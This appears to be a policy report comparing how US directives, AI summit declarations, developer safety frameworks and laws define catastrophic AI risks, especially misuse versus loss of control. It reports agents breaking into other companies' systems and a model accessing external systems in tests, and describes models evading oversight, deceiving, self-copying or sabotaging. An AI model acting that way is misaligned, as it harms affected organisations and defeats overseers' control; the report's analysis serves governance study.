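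The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the accord's text. Each company agreed to set up four layers of control: internal monitoring, a team that checks the monitoring, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee. The monitoring covers the "capabilities and alignment" of models in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. Alignment means how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. The companies also agreed to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

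That last commitment again addresses the risk of AI autonomy, now in a form that the Commerce Department could have called demonstrable. In 2023 Biden had to anticipate models that might evade control. By September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported that their agents had broken into other companies' systems. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* links the growing concern about AI to those reports.

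The accord is voluntary, and Trump described it as morally binding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it creates no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method, so each company can choose who checks it and, to some extent, how. Two companies could pass their audits after very different tests. The signatories wrote that it might make sense to make the steps law later.

The government has since added deadlines. After officials met the companies in early December, iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci* (2026) reported that the companies had promised to have internal teams and outside auditors in place by the end of the year. Their board committees are to meet by 31 January 2027.

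### The Super Intelligence Force and the Justice Department

On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal work on AI, and put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge. UA.News' *Trump announces US Super Intelligence Force* cites a Deutsche Welle report that the White House had released no official details of the force's powers, and that *The Wall Street Journal* and *Politico* had seen a copy of its charter.

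The group's reported charter includes biosecurity, water, finance, energy, transport, agriculture and emergency services, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. It also requires the group to report to Trump within 120 days on AI risks, including cybersecurity and civil liberties, on standards for advanced models, and on the possible consequences of excessive regulation. This brings back civil liberties, a theme of Biden's directives, but a topic in a report is a much weaker commitment than a section of tasks for named agencies.

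The group may also consider whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards. The reported wording doesn't specify whether such attempts include only misuse, where users trick a model into answering forbidden questions, or also cases where a model gets around its own restrictions. If those cases are included, the government would again have a legal right to be told about some early signs of loss of control. Biden's order required developers to report test results on self-replication until Trump revoked it. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that a task force can't replace legislation.

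The Justice Department also has a task force. *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (National Law Review, 2026) describes a memorandum of 13 October that directs it to target misuse by foreign states, international criminal organisations, and people or companies engaged in fraud. One would expect prosecutors to focus on human wrongdoers because they can't charge a model with a crime, so the memorandum is poor evidence that officials think malfunctions matter less than misuse.

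### Talks with China

The American and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement covered one catastrophic use of AI and did not require either side to estimate how likely that use was.

Trump and Xi returned to the subject in September 2026. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* that the United States had announced a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, with the next exchange due by November. The Chinese statement called the dialogue the China–US AI Dialogue, according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*.

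An incident channel could be useful even if governments don't agree on which risk comes first. If an AI agent attacked a Chinese power company from American servers, the Chinese government would need to know quickly whether the US government had ordered the attack, a criminal had launched it, or a company had lost control of its software. The same channel would serve in all three cases, so it is weak evidence of how governments rank the risks. But it may limit the damage from a runaway agent more than a ranking would.

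### What survived the change of government

Commentary often suggests that only cyber and CBRN threats stayed in US federal policy after the change of president. Readers can check this claim against the table.

| Domain | Biden, 2023–24 | Trump, 2025 | Trump, 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | In the dual-use definition; NSA to test | In the testing institute's focus and the Action Plan | Decide which models the June order covers; in the accord | Kept and expanded |
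| Biological and chemical weapons | In the definition; Homeland Security report | In the institute's focus; DNA screening | In the accord, but not in the June benchmark | Kept |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | In the definition; Energy to test | In the Action Plan | Not named in the accord | Kept, less prominent |
| Autonomy and human control | In the definition; "system autonomy" tests | Dropped from the institute's list; control research in the Action Plan | Unintended hacking in the accord | Dropped, then partly restored |
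| Bias | Discrimination by AI systems | "Ideological bias" in models | No commitment in the accord | Meaning reversed |
| Civil rights | A separate section of tasks | Opposition to Colorado's discrimination law | Civil liberties in the Force's reported charter | Mostly dropped |
| Misinformation | Named as a harm; labelling of AI content | Removal from the risk framework recommended | No commitment in the accord | Mostly dropped |

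Cyber risk appears in every major document, and by June 2026 it had become the deciding test. Biological and chemical threats appear more consistently than nuclear and radiological ones, so "CBRN" is too neat a label. The difference may be partly administrative. Testing AI models for nuclear risks uses secret Department of Energy data, and even in 2024 Biden kept that testing out of the AI Safety Institute's work.

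The second half is wrong about autonomy. Autonomy disappeared from one list in June 2025, but it returned within weeks as a research subject and later in the accord as a commitment by companies. No president has publicly reissued an instruction for a named agency to test models for autonomy by a fixed date. Such an instruction is the strongest form of priority a directive can give.

Concern about cyber and biological threats persisted under both the Biden and Trump administrations, despite their hostility to each other. This is some evidence that the case for concern is persuasive. The evidence is limited because many of the same agencies and career officials advised both presidents, and because the parties disagreed about discrimination and misinformation long before ChatGPT, while both opposed foreign hacking.

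### Whether any directive names loss of control

None of the main lists of dangers in these documents uses the phrase "loss of control", but several cover parts of the concept. Biden's 2023 definition includes a model's ability to evade control, and the 2024 memorandum adds malicious behaviour a model carries out by itself. The accord covers models' actual behaviour, but only when they break into technical systems. A model that deceived its developers without hacking anything would fall under "alignment", which the accord leaves each company to define.

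None of the directives sets out what the government should do if nobody can shut a system down. In 2026, American agencies published voluntary practices for dealing with AI agents that undermine their operators' controls. These come closer, but they are guidance for organisations and do not assign any agency to lead a national response.

Trump's statements give little reason to expect such a plan soon. Hindustan Times reports that he has repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax" and blamed "negative forces" for concerns like those of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei had written about loss of control and called for slower development. Trump and Amodei both supported the accord despite this disagreement. A company could promise that its models won't break into other people's computers because it fears human extinction or because it wants to avoid a lawsuit.

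## Negotiated statements: the summits at Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and Delhi

Governments negotiated texts at four AI summits between November 2023 and February 2026, and none of the main texts gives a probability for any danger. Summit diplomacy depends on governments being able to endorse the same words for different reasons. Officials circulate a draft, soften or delete whatever an important participant won't accept, and publish the rest. The final text shows what wording many governments could accept and is not a finding about likelihood.

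If a danger appears in a summit statement, no government objected strongly enough to have it removed. Omissions are harder to interpret. Perhaps nobody proposed the subject, one delegation blocked it, or the host thought it belonged elsewhere. Early drafts would help to show why a subject was left out, but governments rarely publish them.

| | Bletchley, November 2023 | Seoul (ministers), May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 | Delhi, February 2026 |
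|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 28 countries and the EU | 27 countries and the EU | 58 countries on the day, without the US and UK | 87 countries, the EU and a UN fund |
| Cyberattacks | "Cybersecurity" | Not named as a severe risk | Not named | Only "security in AI systems" |
| Biological and chemical weapons | "Biotechnology" | Help for non-state actors | Not named | Not named |
| Loss of control | "Issues of control" | Evading human oversight | Not named | Not named |
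| Disinformation | A risk AI may amplify | Not named | Risks to the integrity of information | Not named |
| Work | Employment listed among areas at risk | Retraining | A priority | Skills and retraining |
| Environment | Only as something AI could help | Energy and resource use | A priority | Energy efficiency |

### Bletchley: misuse and control in one sentence

The United States and China both signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). The signatories wrote that substantial risks could come from "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control". They were "especially concerned by such risks" in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and where frontier AI could amplify disinformation. They also saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional".

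In the sentence about cybersecurity and biotechnology, "such risks" refers to both misuse and problems of control, so the sentence also covers an AI agent that hacks a company without anyone asking it to, as agents did in 2026.

The Bletchley Declaration came close to ranking frontier risks above present harms. It called bias, privacy and similar issues "critically important" and affirmed the urgency of addressing them, but it called understanding and acting on frontier risks "especially urgent". It did not rank misuse above loss of control.

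### The Bletchley roundtables

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) contains the chairs' summaries of the eight roundtable discussions held on the summit's first day. Misuse and loss of control had separate sessions. The group on misuse, led by the Canadian minister François-Philippe Champagne, said that systems like GPT-4 already made it "slightly easier" for unsophisticated attackers to carry out cyberattacks or design biological or chemical weapons, and that the risk would grow as models improved and spread.

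The group led by the Singaporean minister Josephine Teo discussed loss of control as a future possibility. It said that current systems were fairly easy to control because they needed prompting, planned badly and could do little in the real world, and that they posed no existential risk. The group was unsure whether anyone could ever build a system that would substantially evade human control, but it saw too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from later systems.

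The control group had weaker evidence than the misuse group but proposed a stronger response. It said it might be suitable to restrict or even pause some aspects of frontier development in the near term. The misuse group wanted research, testing and government action to complement companies' safeguards. A large enough potential harm can justify the stronger response, so a distant risk isn't necessarily a low priority.

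A fourth group, under Marietje Schaake of Stanford University, described known frontier AI as an "existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". The group on loss of control had used "existential" when discussing AI systems that people could no longer control. Two ministers at Bletchley could therefore agree that AI posed an existential threat and mean different things by it.

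The British government's own account, *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), reported that participants found misuse, loss of control and leaps in capability "particularly pressing". These were the subjects of the first three roundtables, and Britain had named misuse and loss of control as the summit's focus beforehand. The summary also acknowledged "a range of views as to which risks should be prioritised", and civil society groups protested that the summit neglected present harms. Its claim that these three risks were pressing is therefore weaker evidence of agreement than the declaration, which every delegation had to accept.

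### Seoul: severe risks

Six months later, ministers at the AI Seoul Summit defined the dangers more precisely in the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They recognised that a model could pose "severe risks" if it meaningfully helped non-state actors to develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons, or if it had the "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", for instance by deceiving people, getting around safeguards, or copying itself and adapting without permission.

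The ministers gave these dangers equal standing and nearly identical wording. They did not name cyberattacks as a severe risk, although the British co-hosts had ranked digital risks first seven months earlier. The ministers were giving examples, so the omission probably doesn't mean they thought cyberattacks were minor. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* likewise describes what severe risks "could include". Limiting the weapons example to non-state actors made it easier to accept, since no government had to discuss its own weapons research.

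The 27 countries that signed at Seoul included two new signatories, Mexico and New Zealand, but not Brazil, China or Ireland, which had signed at Bletchley. MLex (2024) reported that China attended the ministerial meetings but did not join the agreements. China therefore never endorsed the more specific wording on loss of control.

At Seoul, the ministers planned to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. Companies made separate commitments on thresholds. The ministers also broadened the agenda by giving innovation and inclusivity their own sections in the statement, alongside safety.

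### Paris: inclusion, sustainability and work

The Paris statement of February 2025, from a summit chaired by France and India, was about "inclusive and sustainable" AI and contained no such thresholds. The signatories wanted to narrow digital divides, shape the future of work and make AI sustainable for people and the planet. They also warned against market concentration, as The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported.

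The Paris statement mentioned safety mainly as one of several qualities AI should have. One of its priorities was to make AI "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". It also commended the earlier summits for their work on safety and promised to keep addressing risks to the integrity of information. It did not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

The United States and Britain did not sign the statement. Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported for Reuters that the United States gave no immediate reason, and that a British spokesperson said the country would only sign up to initiatives in its national interest. Britain also complained that the statement did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Britain apparently wanted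 the statement to say more about security, while the American government wanted less talk of safety.

### Delhi: a text without the word "risk"

The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi is mostly about access to AI, economic growth, science and skills. The words "risk", "safety" and "harm" do not appear in it. The passage closest to those subjects recognises "the importance of security in AI systems", along with industry-led voluntary measures and "appropriate policy frameworks".

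The language had moved a long way between Bletchley and Delhi. Governments wrote at Bletchley that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" was "especially urgent", but at Delhi they wrote only that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important".

The change won more support. The United States, Britain, China, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel endorsed the Delhi text. One official copy lists 87 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports 88 endorsements at the time of the declaration's release, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives 91.

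Companies' voluntary commitments had changed too. The first of two made at Delhi concerned evidence about AI's effects on jobs, skills and productivity, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*.

### Why the language changed

The hosts' priorities explain most of the shift. Britain held a "Safety Summit", France an "Action Summit", and India an "Impact Summit". These hosts each chose the subject before governments agreed on the text. Most of the headings in the Delhi declaration come from the Indian summit's seven themes.

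The lists of signatories support this explanation. Of the 28 countries that signed at Bletchley, all but Nigeria and Türkiye also endorsed the Delhi declaration. These 26 governments accepted a warning of catastrophic harm in 2023 and a text without the word "risk" in 2026. Some may have become less worried, but more likely most of them signed the text the host presented.

Wider membership probably mattered as well. The number of African countries rose from three at Bletchley to 12 at Delhi. A country with little computing power and few AI companies has good reason to care more about access than about dangerous models built elsewhere. But Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya and Rwanda, all in the Global South, had accepted Bletchley's warning about catastrophe, and many of Delhi's new signatories were wealthy European countries, such as Austria, Denmark and Norway.

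The size of the group may have mattered more than who was in it. If each government had a 2% chance of refusing a sentence, and one refusal removed it, the sentence would survive 57% of the time with 28 governments (0.98²⁸) but only 17% of the time with 87 (0.98⁸⁷). Real governments influence each other and don't all have a veto, but a larger group still tends to produce a vaguer text, even if its new members are no more sceptical than the old ones.

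The timeline weakens the case that American opposition to safety language kept a warning about catastrophe out of the Paris statement. The Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025) records that EU governments had approved the statement by the evening of 6 February. The next day officials circulated the Council's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) with only a minor change to the title. The new Trump administration had at most 17 days to influence it, and France had chosen its themes much earlier. The United States then rejected the statement even though it contained no such warning.

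The explanation works better for Delhi. The emphasis on "security" and voluntary measures led by industry fits the Trump administration's policy, and this time the United States signed. India may have chosen those words to get the American signature, but they also suited its focus on growth. Without the drafts, nobody outside the negotiations can tell which reason mattered more.

### Smaller groups and other forums

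Concern about catastrophe faded from the summit declarations but continued elsewhere, partly in a smaller group, as it had from the start. On the second day at Bletchley, ten countries and the EU met AI companies to discuss testing, as the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records. In the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), the same ten countries and the EU backed cooperation between AI safety institutes. An international network of these institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024.

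A group of ten can agree on details that 87 governments would not, such as how to test a model. But China, home to some of the leading AI developers, was not among the ten, so any testing methods the group agrees on don't bind Chinese companies. More recent talks between the American and Chinese governments have yet to produce common testing methods.

The United Nations, which has a wider membership than any of the summits, also continued to discuss catastrophic risks. Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026) describes the danger as part of the central question at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026. That September, Yoshua Bengio told the Security Council that AI companies themselves admitted catastrophic risks, and he called for licensing of frontier AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab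 chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). Such briefings are much easier to arrange than declarations because governments can hear a warning without having to agree on a text.

In November 2026, President Macron of France, who had hosted the Paris summit, returned to the subject with the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The call is separate from the 2025 statement, though the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives it a name easily confused with that statement's. The companies that signed the call agreed to disclose known risks and to provide ways of interrupting their models. Scientists at one of the Bletchley roundtables had asked for "non-removable off switches" three years earlier. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), evaluations are to cover both malicious use and loss of control, with non-sensitive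 results in a public directory.

The leaders of only six countries signed at first: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) also lists ten companies as signatories, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Google, Meta or xAI. The French announcement included no timetable or penalties, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that the call lacked enforcement power, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). Still, 21 months earlier Macron had overseen a statement that left out loss of control. The difference suggests that the 2025 wording reflected the purpose of that summit more than a settled French view that the danger was small.

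### Geneva, June 2027

Switzerland will host the next summit on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists two priorities, prosperity for all and "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". That restores safety to the agenda, though "safe use" could mean anything from accurate medical chatbots to preventing an engineered pandemic. The Swiss government has deliberately left room for new developments and plans to consult governments, businesses, researchers and civil society before the summit, so they could still propose more specific wording. The United Arab Emirates will host the following summit in 2028, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026).

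## Developers' frameworks and legal definitions of catastrophic risk

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris. A safety framework is a developer's public policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when they appear. Lawmakers and officials in several countries have since written lists of dangers similar to the companies' own. The lists may be similar because many experts reached the same conclusion separately, or because they copied each other.

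Most frameworks use capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer requires extra safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out a typical process. The company works out how a model could lead to severe harm and identifies the minimum capabilities the model would need. It then tests new models for signs that they are close to having those capabilities. If a model reaches a threshold, the company adds safeguards and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

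### The lists compared

Anthropic's voluntary framework is the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and its separate *Frontier Compliance Framework* meets the requirements of California's SB 53. OpenAI's voluntary framework is the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and its separate *Frontier Governance Framework* covers California law and the EU's Code of Practice. Google DeepMind has one framework, and Meta's current one is the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*.

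The EU published its Code in July 2025 as a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are state laws. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, from September 2025, is official guidance.

In the table, "voluntary", "compliance" and "both" show which of a company's documents cover a domain. "No" means the text has no category for that domain.

| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | EU Code | SB 53 and RAISE Act | China's Framework 2.0 |
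|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Compliance | Both | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only without meaningful human oversight | Yes |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Both | Both | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Compliance | Compliance | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Nuclear |
| Manipulation | No | Compliance | Yes | No | Yes | No | As a social risk |
| AI research automation | Voluntary | Both | Yes | No | Under loss of control | No | No |
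| Loss of control | Both | Compliance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Chemical and biological weapons are the only domain that all four companies' voluntary frameworks fully cover. Anthropic's framework has no threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's framework tracks AI self-improvement, but it puts other abilities relevant to loss of control, such as autonomous replication, in a lower class called "research categories". The Decoder describes these as areas that OpenAI does not yet understand well or cannot test adequately.

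The EU Code treats loss of control the same as CBRN weapons, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Developers must always assess all four risks, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They must use the same process for each and repeat it until every risk is acceptable. The drafters disagreed over which risks to list. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, notes that early drafts also included infringement of fundamental rights.

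Developers may list a risk without testing for it extensively. OpenAI includes nuclear weapons in its compliance document but builds safeguards mainly against biological and chemical threats. It explains that much of the necessary nuclear knowledge is classified, so nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting, and that an attacker would also need fissile material.

### Thresholds in numbers

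SB 53's threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Goodwin (2025) lists the scenarios that count: the model helps to create or release a CBRN weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without "meaningful human oversight", or evades its developer's control. Harm from information that was already public does not count.

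The oversight condition makes the law's coverage of cyberattacks narrow. People approved each break-in in the GTG-1002 spying campaign, so a similar attack might fall outside the definition however much damage it did. The cyberattacks the law covers are closer to an AI system acting by itself than to ordinary criminal misuse.

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same figure as in Executive Order 14110. The California law places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU AI Act has no casualty threshold. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure, poses systemic risk.

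New York's RAISE Act originally set the threshold at 100 or more deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it. She signed the amended version in March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* confirms that the amended version has the same definition of catastrophic risk as SB 53. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

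Anthropic deliberately uses a much higher standard in its voluntary policy, which applies "catastrophic risk" to dangers such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons concerns events at least as bad as Covid-19, which caused more than 7 million reported deaths, about 140,000 times California's figure. Anthropic and a California regulator can therefore agree on the facts about a risk and still disagree about whether it is catastrophic.

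A cyberattack could easily cause $1 billion in damage without threatening civilisation, which may explain why Anthropic's voluntary policy has no cyber threshold. Anthropic's proposal for federal legislation, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, still lists cyberattacks as one of four risks, along with biological weapons, loss of control and automated research.

### Different definitions of loss of control

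The EU Code defines loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", a phrase OpenAI repeats in its compliance document. California's SB 53 focuses instead on the model's behavior. It covers a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", but only if this could cause the required deaths, injuries or damage in one incident. If people gradually became unable to do without a model, that could meet the EU definition but would be hard to fit under California's.

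Anthropic's threshold for "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings" applies when people rely heavily on a model that has access to sensitive assets and could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. The company expects this danger to arise first inside AI companies, where a model could influence how they train its successors. A model could meet the threshold during routine work on its developer's own computers, without escaping them.

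The Chinese framework also uses "loss of control" in another sense. Carnegie Endowment (2025) quotes its warning about "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons". Here people lose control of dangerous knowledge, which most Western texts would call misuse. But the framework also has a new principle of keeping AI under human control. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in a commentary reported by China Daily that the principle must guard against "runaway risks that could threaten human survival".

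All these texts get a "yes" in the table, so it overstates how far they agree.

### The order of borrowing

The dates show who could have copied whom:

- September 2023: Anthropic publishes the first framework. The testing organisation METR had introduced the idea that year, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.
- October 2023: The UK government asks leading companies to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley summit, and issues its own paper on good practice.
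- Late 2023: OpenAI publishes a trial version of its framework, covering cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion and model autonomy.
- May 2024: Google DeepMind publishes a framework covering autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research. Days later, the 16 companies make their commitments at Seoul.
- September 2024: China publishes the first version of its framework.
- February 2025: Meta publishes its first framework, which Meta describes as in line with its Seoul commitments.
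- July to December 2025: The EU publishes its Code, China publishes version 2.0, and California and New York enact their laws.
- 2026: New York adopts California's definition, and companies revise their frameworks under the new rules.

The borrowing is sometimes explicit. The first footnote in Google DeepMind's framework cites the British paper, METR, Anthropic and OpenAI. A recital in the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, refers to risks that "international approaches" had already identified, and repeats the Bletchley Declaration's wording about intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the British AI policy research centre GovAI, describes company frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

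Companies have also borrowed wording from the laws. OpenAI's compliance document combines the EU Code's phrase about directing, modifying or shutting down a model with California's phrase about evading control. It then adds California's wording on conduct that would be "murder, assault, extortion, or theft" if a person did it.

After introducing the idea and surveying the companies' policies, METR wrote a model framework for developers, based primarily on the third draft of the EU Code and secondarily on its own survey. A company that uses this template would appear to agree with the EU, but the EU Code is itself partly based on earlier company policies.

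Anthropic's 2023 framework treated a model's ability to replicate itself and adapt as a trigger for stronger safeguards. In October 2024, the company changed it to a prompt for further evaluation. Anthropic explained that it had chosen the original trigger partly to have some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats.

### Why the lists agree

Shared evidence is the most reassuring explanation, and it fits cyber and biological risks fairly well. By the end of 2025, attackers were using AI in real intrusions, and developers had added biological safeguards as a precaution. But OpenAI's first framework covered the main domains in 2023, when the UK government still described current models' effect on both risks as limited. Later evidence therefore can't explain why a domain was first included, though it can justify keeping it on the list.

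Shared authors and advisers also explain some of the wording. The European Commission appointed independent experts, who describe themselves as having experience in industry, academia and policymaking, to draft the Code's safety and security chapter. The chairs included Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the *International AI Safety Report*, and Marietje Schaake, who had led a roundtable at Bletchley.

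California state senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047, the bill Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 already covered CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and crimes by autonomous models, and it probably influenced SB 53's list of dangers more than the experts Newsom convened after the veto did. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* summarises the experts' near-term priorities as transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, which are procedures rather than dangers.

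Those procedures show industry influence. SB 53 requires developers to publish a framework but lets them set their own thresholds. Anthropic endorsed the bill, praised its flexibility and said it formalised practices that responsible labs already followed. A company that already has a framework gains from such a law because its competitors have to do the same work.

The content of the laws, however, suggests that companies did not dictate which dangers to include. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all track the automation of AI research, but SB 53 has no such category. The EU kept manipulation in its Code three months after OpenAI stopped tracking it. California lowered its casualty threshold from 100 to 50 while the bill was before the legislature, which brought more risks within the law. Industry was also divided over the bill. The California State Assembly recorded that TechNet, a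 trade group for technology companies, opposed it unless legislators amended it.

China's framework is the most likely to be an independent list. The first version, from September 2024, already barred training on sensitive data about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles, according to DLA Piper (2024). No Western text in the table mentions missiles, and the grouping resembles older arms-control lists more than a company framework. But China had signed the Bletchley Declaration ten months before that version appeared. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* reports that an official at the country's cyber-emergency centre said version 2.0 "aligns with global trends in AI development", so its drafters were clearly watching other countries.

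The best explanation for the texts' similarity is that they drew on some of the same people and documents. Industry influence best explains why the American laws regulate through company frameworks. So far, evidence has been more a reason to keep risk domains on the lists than to add them.

### What copying does to the evidence

Suppose a careful assessor would list a danger 80% of the time if it deserved a place and 40% of the time if it didn't. Seeing the danger on one list then doubles the odds that it deserves its place (0.8 ÷ 0.4 = 2). Someone who initially put the probability that it does at 50% should raise it to about 67%.

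If eight assessors worked independently and all listed the danger, the ratio would be 2⁸, or 256, and the probability would rise to 99.6%. If the other seven had copied the first, the reader would see the same eight matching lists, but the ratio would still be 2 and the probability 67%.

The real texts are somewhere in between. Companies and legislators have sometimes added or removed items, so keeping an item reflects some judgement. If the eight lists contained about as much information as three independent ones, the ratio would be 8 and the probability 89%. Three is only a guess, but the compliance documents should add almost nothing to the count because companies wrote them to match the laws. The amended RAISE Act adds very little for the same reason.

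Even complete independence would show only that a danger belongs on the list, not that it is more likely or more serious than the others.

### Persuasion and other disagreements

A developer's departures from the common list can be more informative than its agreement with it, because departing requires a decision. In April 2025 OpenAI reduced its tracked categories to three: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It dropped persuasion, which the trial version of its framework had tracked, and did not keep it even as a research category.

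Under the new rules, OpenAI tracks a capability only if the danger it poses is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. The company argued that persuasion called for a society-wide response and for controls on how people use its products, and it planned to rely on measures such as restricting political campaigning and monitoring for misuse. Critics replied that a danger requiring a society-wide response may still need testing by the model's developer. Fortune (2025) reported that the wider revision split experts, some of whom welcomed its clearer categories and its attention to autonomous replication.

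The evidence gave OpenAI a reasonable case. AI persuades people in experiments, but researchers had found little sign that it changed the 2024 elections. Monitoring may also reveal more about an influence campaign than a test before release, because a campaign's effect depends on who sees its messages. The last of OpenAI's five criteria is harder to defend because it could exclude a slow decline in public trust, which is neither immediate nor clearly irreversible, however much damage that decline did.

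Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reported that one of the company's competitors, Google DeepMind, added a "harmful manipulation" category in September 2025 for models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings. The EU Code uses the same term. Two other competitors, Anthropic and Meta, have no such category.

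OpenAI returned to manipulation in its compliance document, but calls its approach "exploratory". It estimates the probability and severity of harm from CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but is still working out how to assess manipulation. It also repeats its view that monitoring after release suits the problem better than testing before it, so the EU Code seems to have changed OpenAI's list of risks more than its view of how to handle manipulation.

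Meta's first framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. In 2026, the company announced a new section on loss of control. SB 53 was in force by then, so the addition could reflect a legal duty, new evidence about AI agents, or both.

Incidents may now influence developers' frameworks more than borrowed text does. In August 2026, OpenAI announced it was preparing another version of its voluntary framework after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal cyber tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

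Lists that are based on one another can also share gaps. Framework 2.0 includes emotional dependence on AI systems that imitate people, a harm that the UK government's 2023 forecast missed. None of the four companies' frameworks has a category for it. It is not among the four risks that the EU Code requires developers to consider either, although they must also look for other large-scale risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights.

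## Why misuse comes first and loss of control later

Most security documents published between October 2023 and July 2026 put misuse before loss of control, but rarely because officials compared the two. The clearest explicit ranking, in Annex B, compares only digital, political and physical risks, so it does not include loss of control. The table groups the main documents by how they treat the two dangers.

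| Treatment | Documents |
|---|---|
| Misuse in some detail, loss of control absent or mentioned in passing | Annex B, the NCSC's assessments, the UK's *National Risk Register* and *Chronic Risks Analysis*, the 2026 US threat assessment, the US Commerce Department's list of June 2025, Executive Order 14409 |
| Misuse listed first, but no ranking of the two | The UK's 2023 discussion paper, the *International AI Safety Report* |
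| Both named, with roughly equal standing | Executive Order 14110, the Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul ministerial statement, the EU Code, SB 53 |
| Neither named | The Paris statement, the Delhi declaration |

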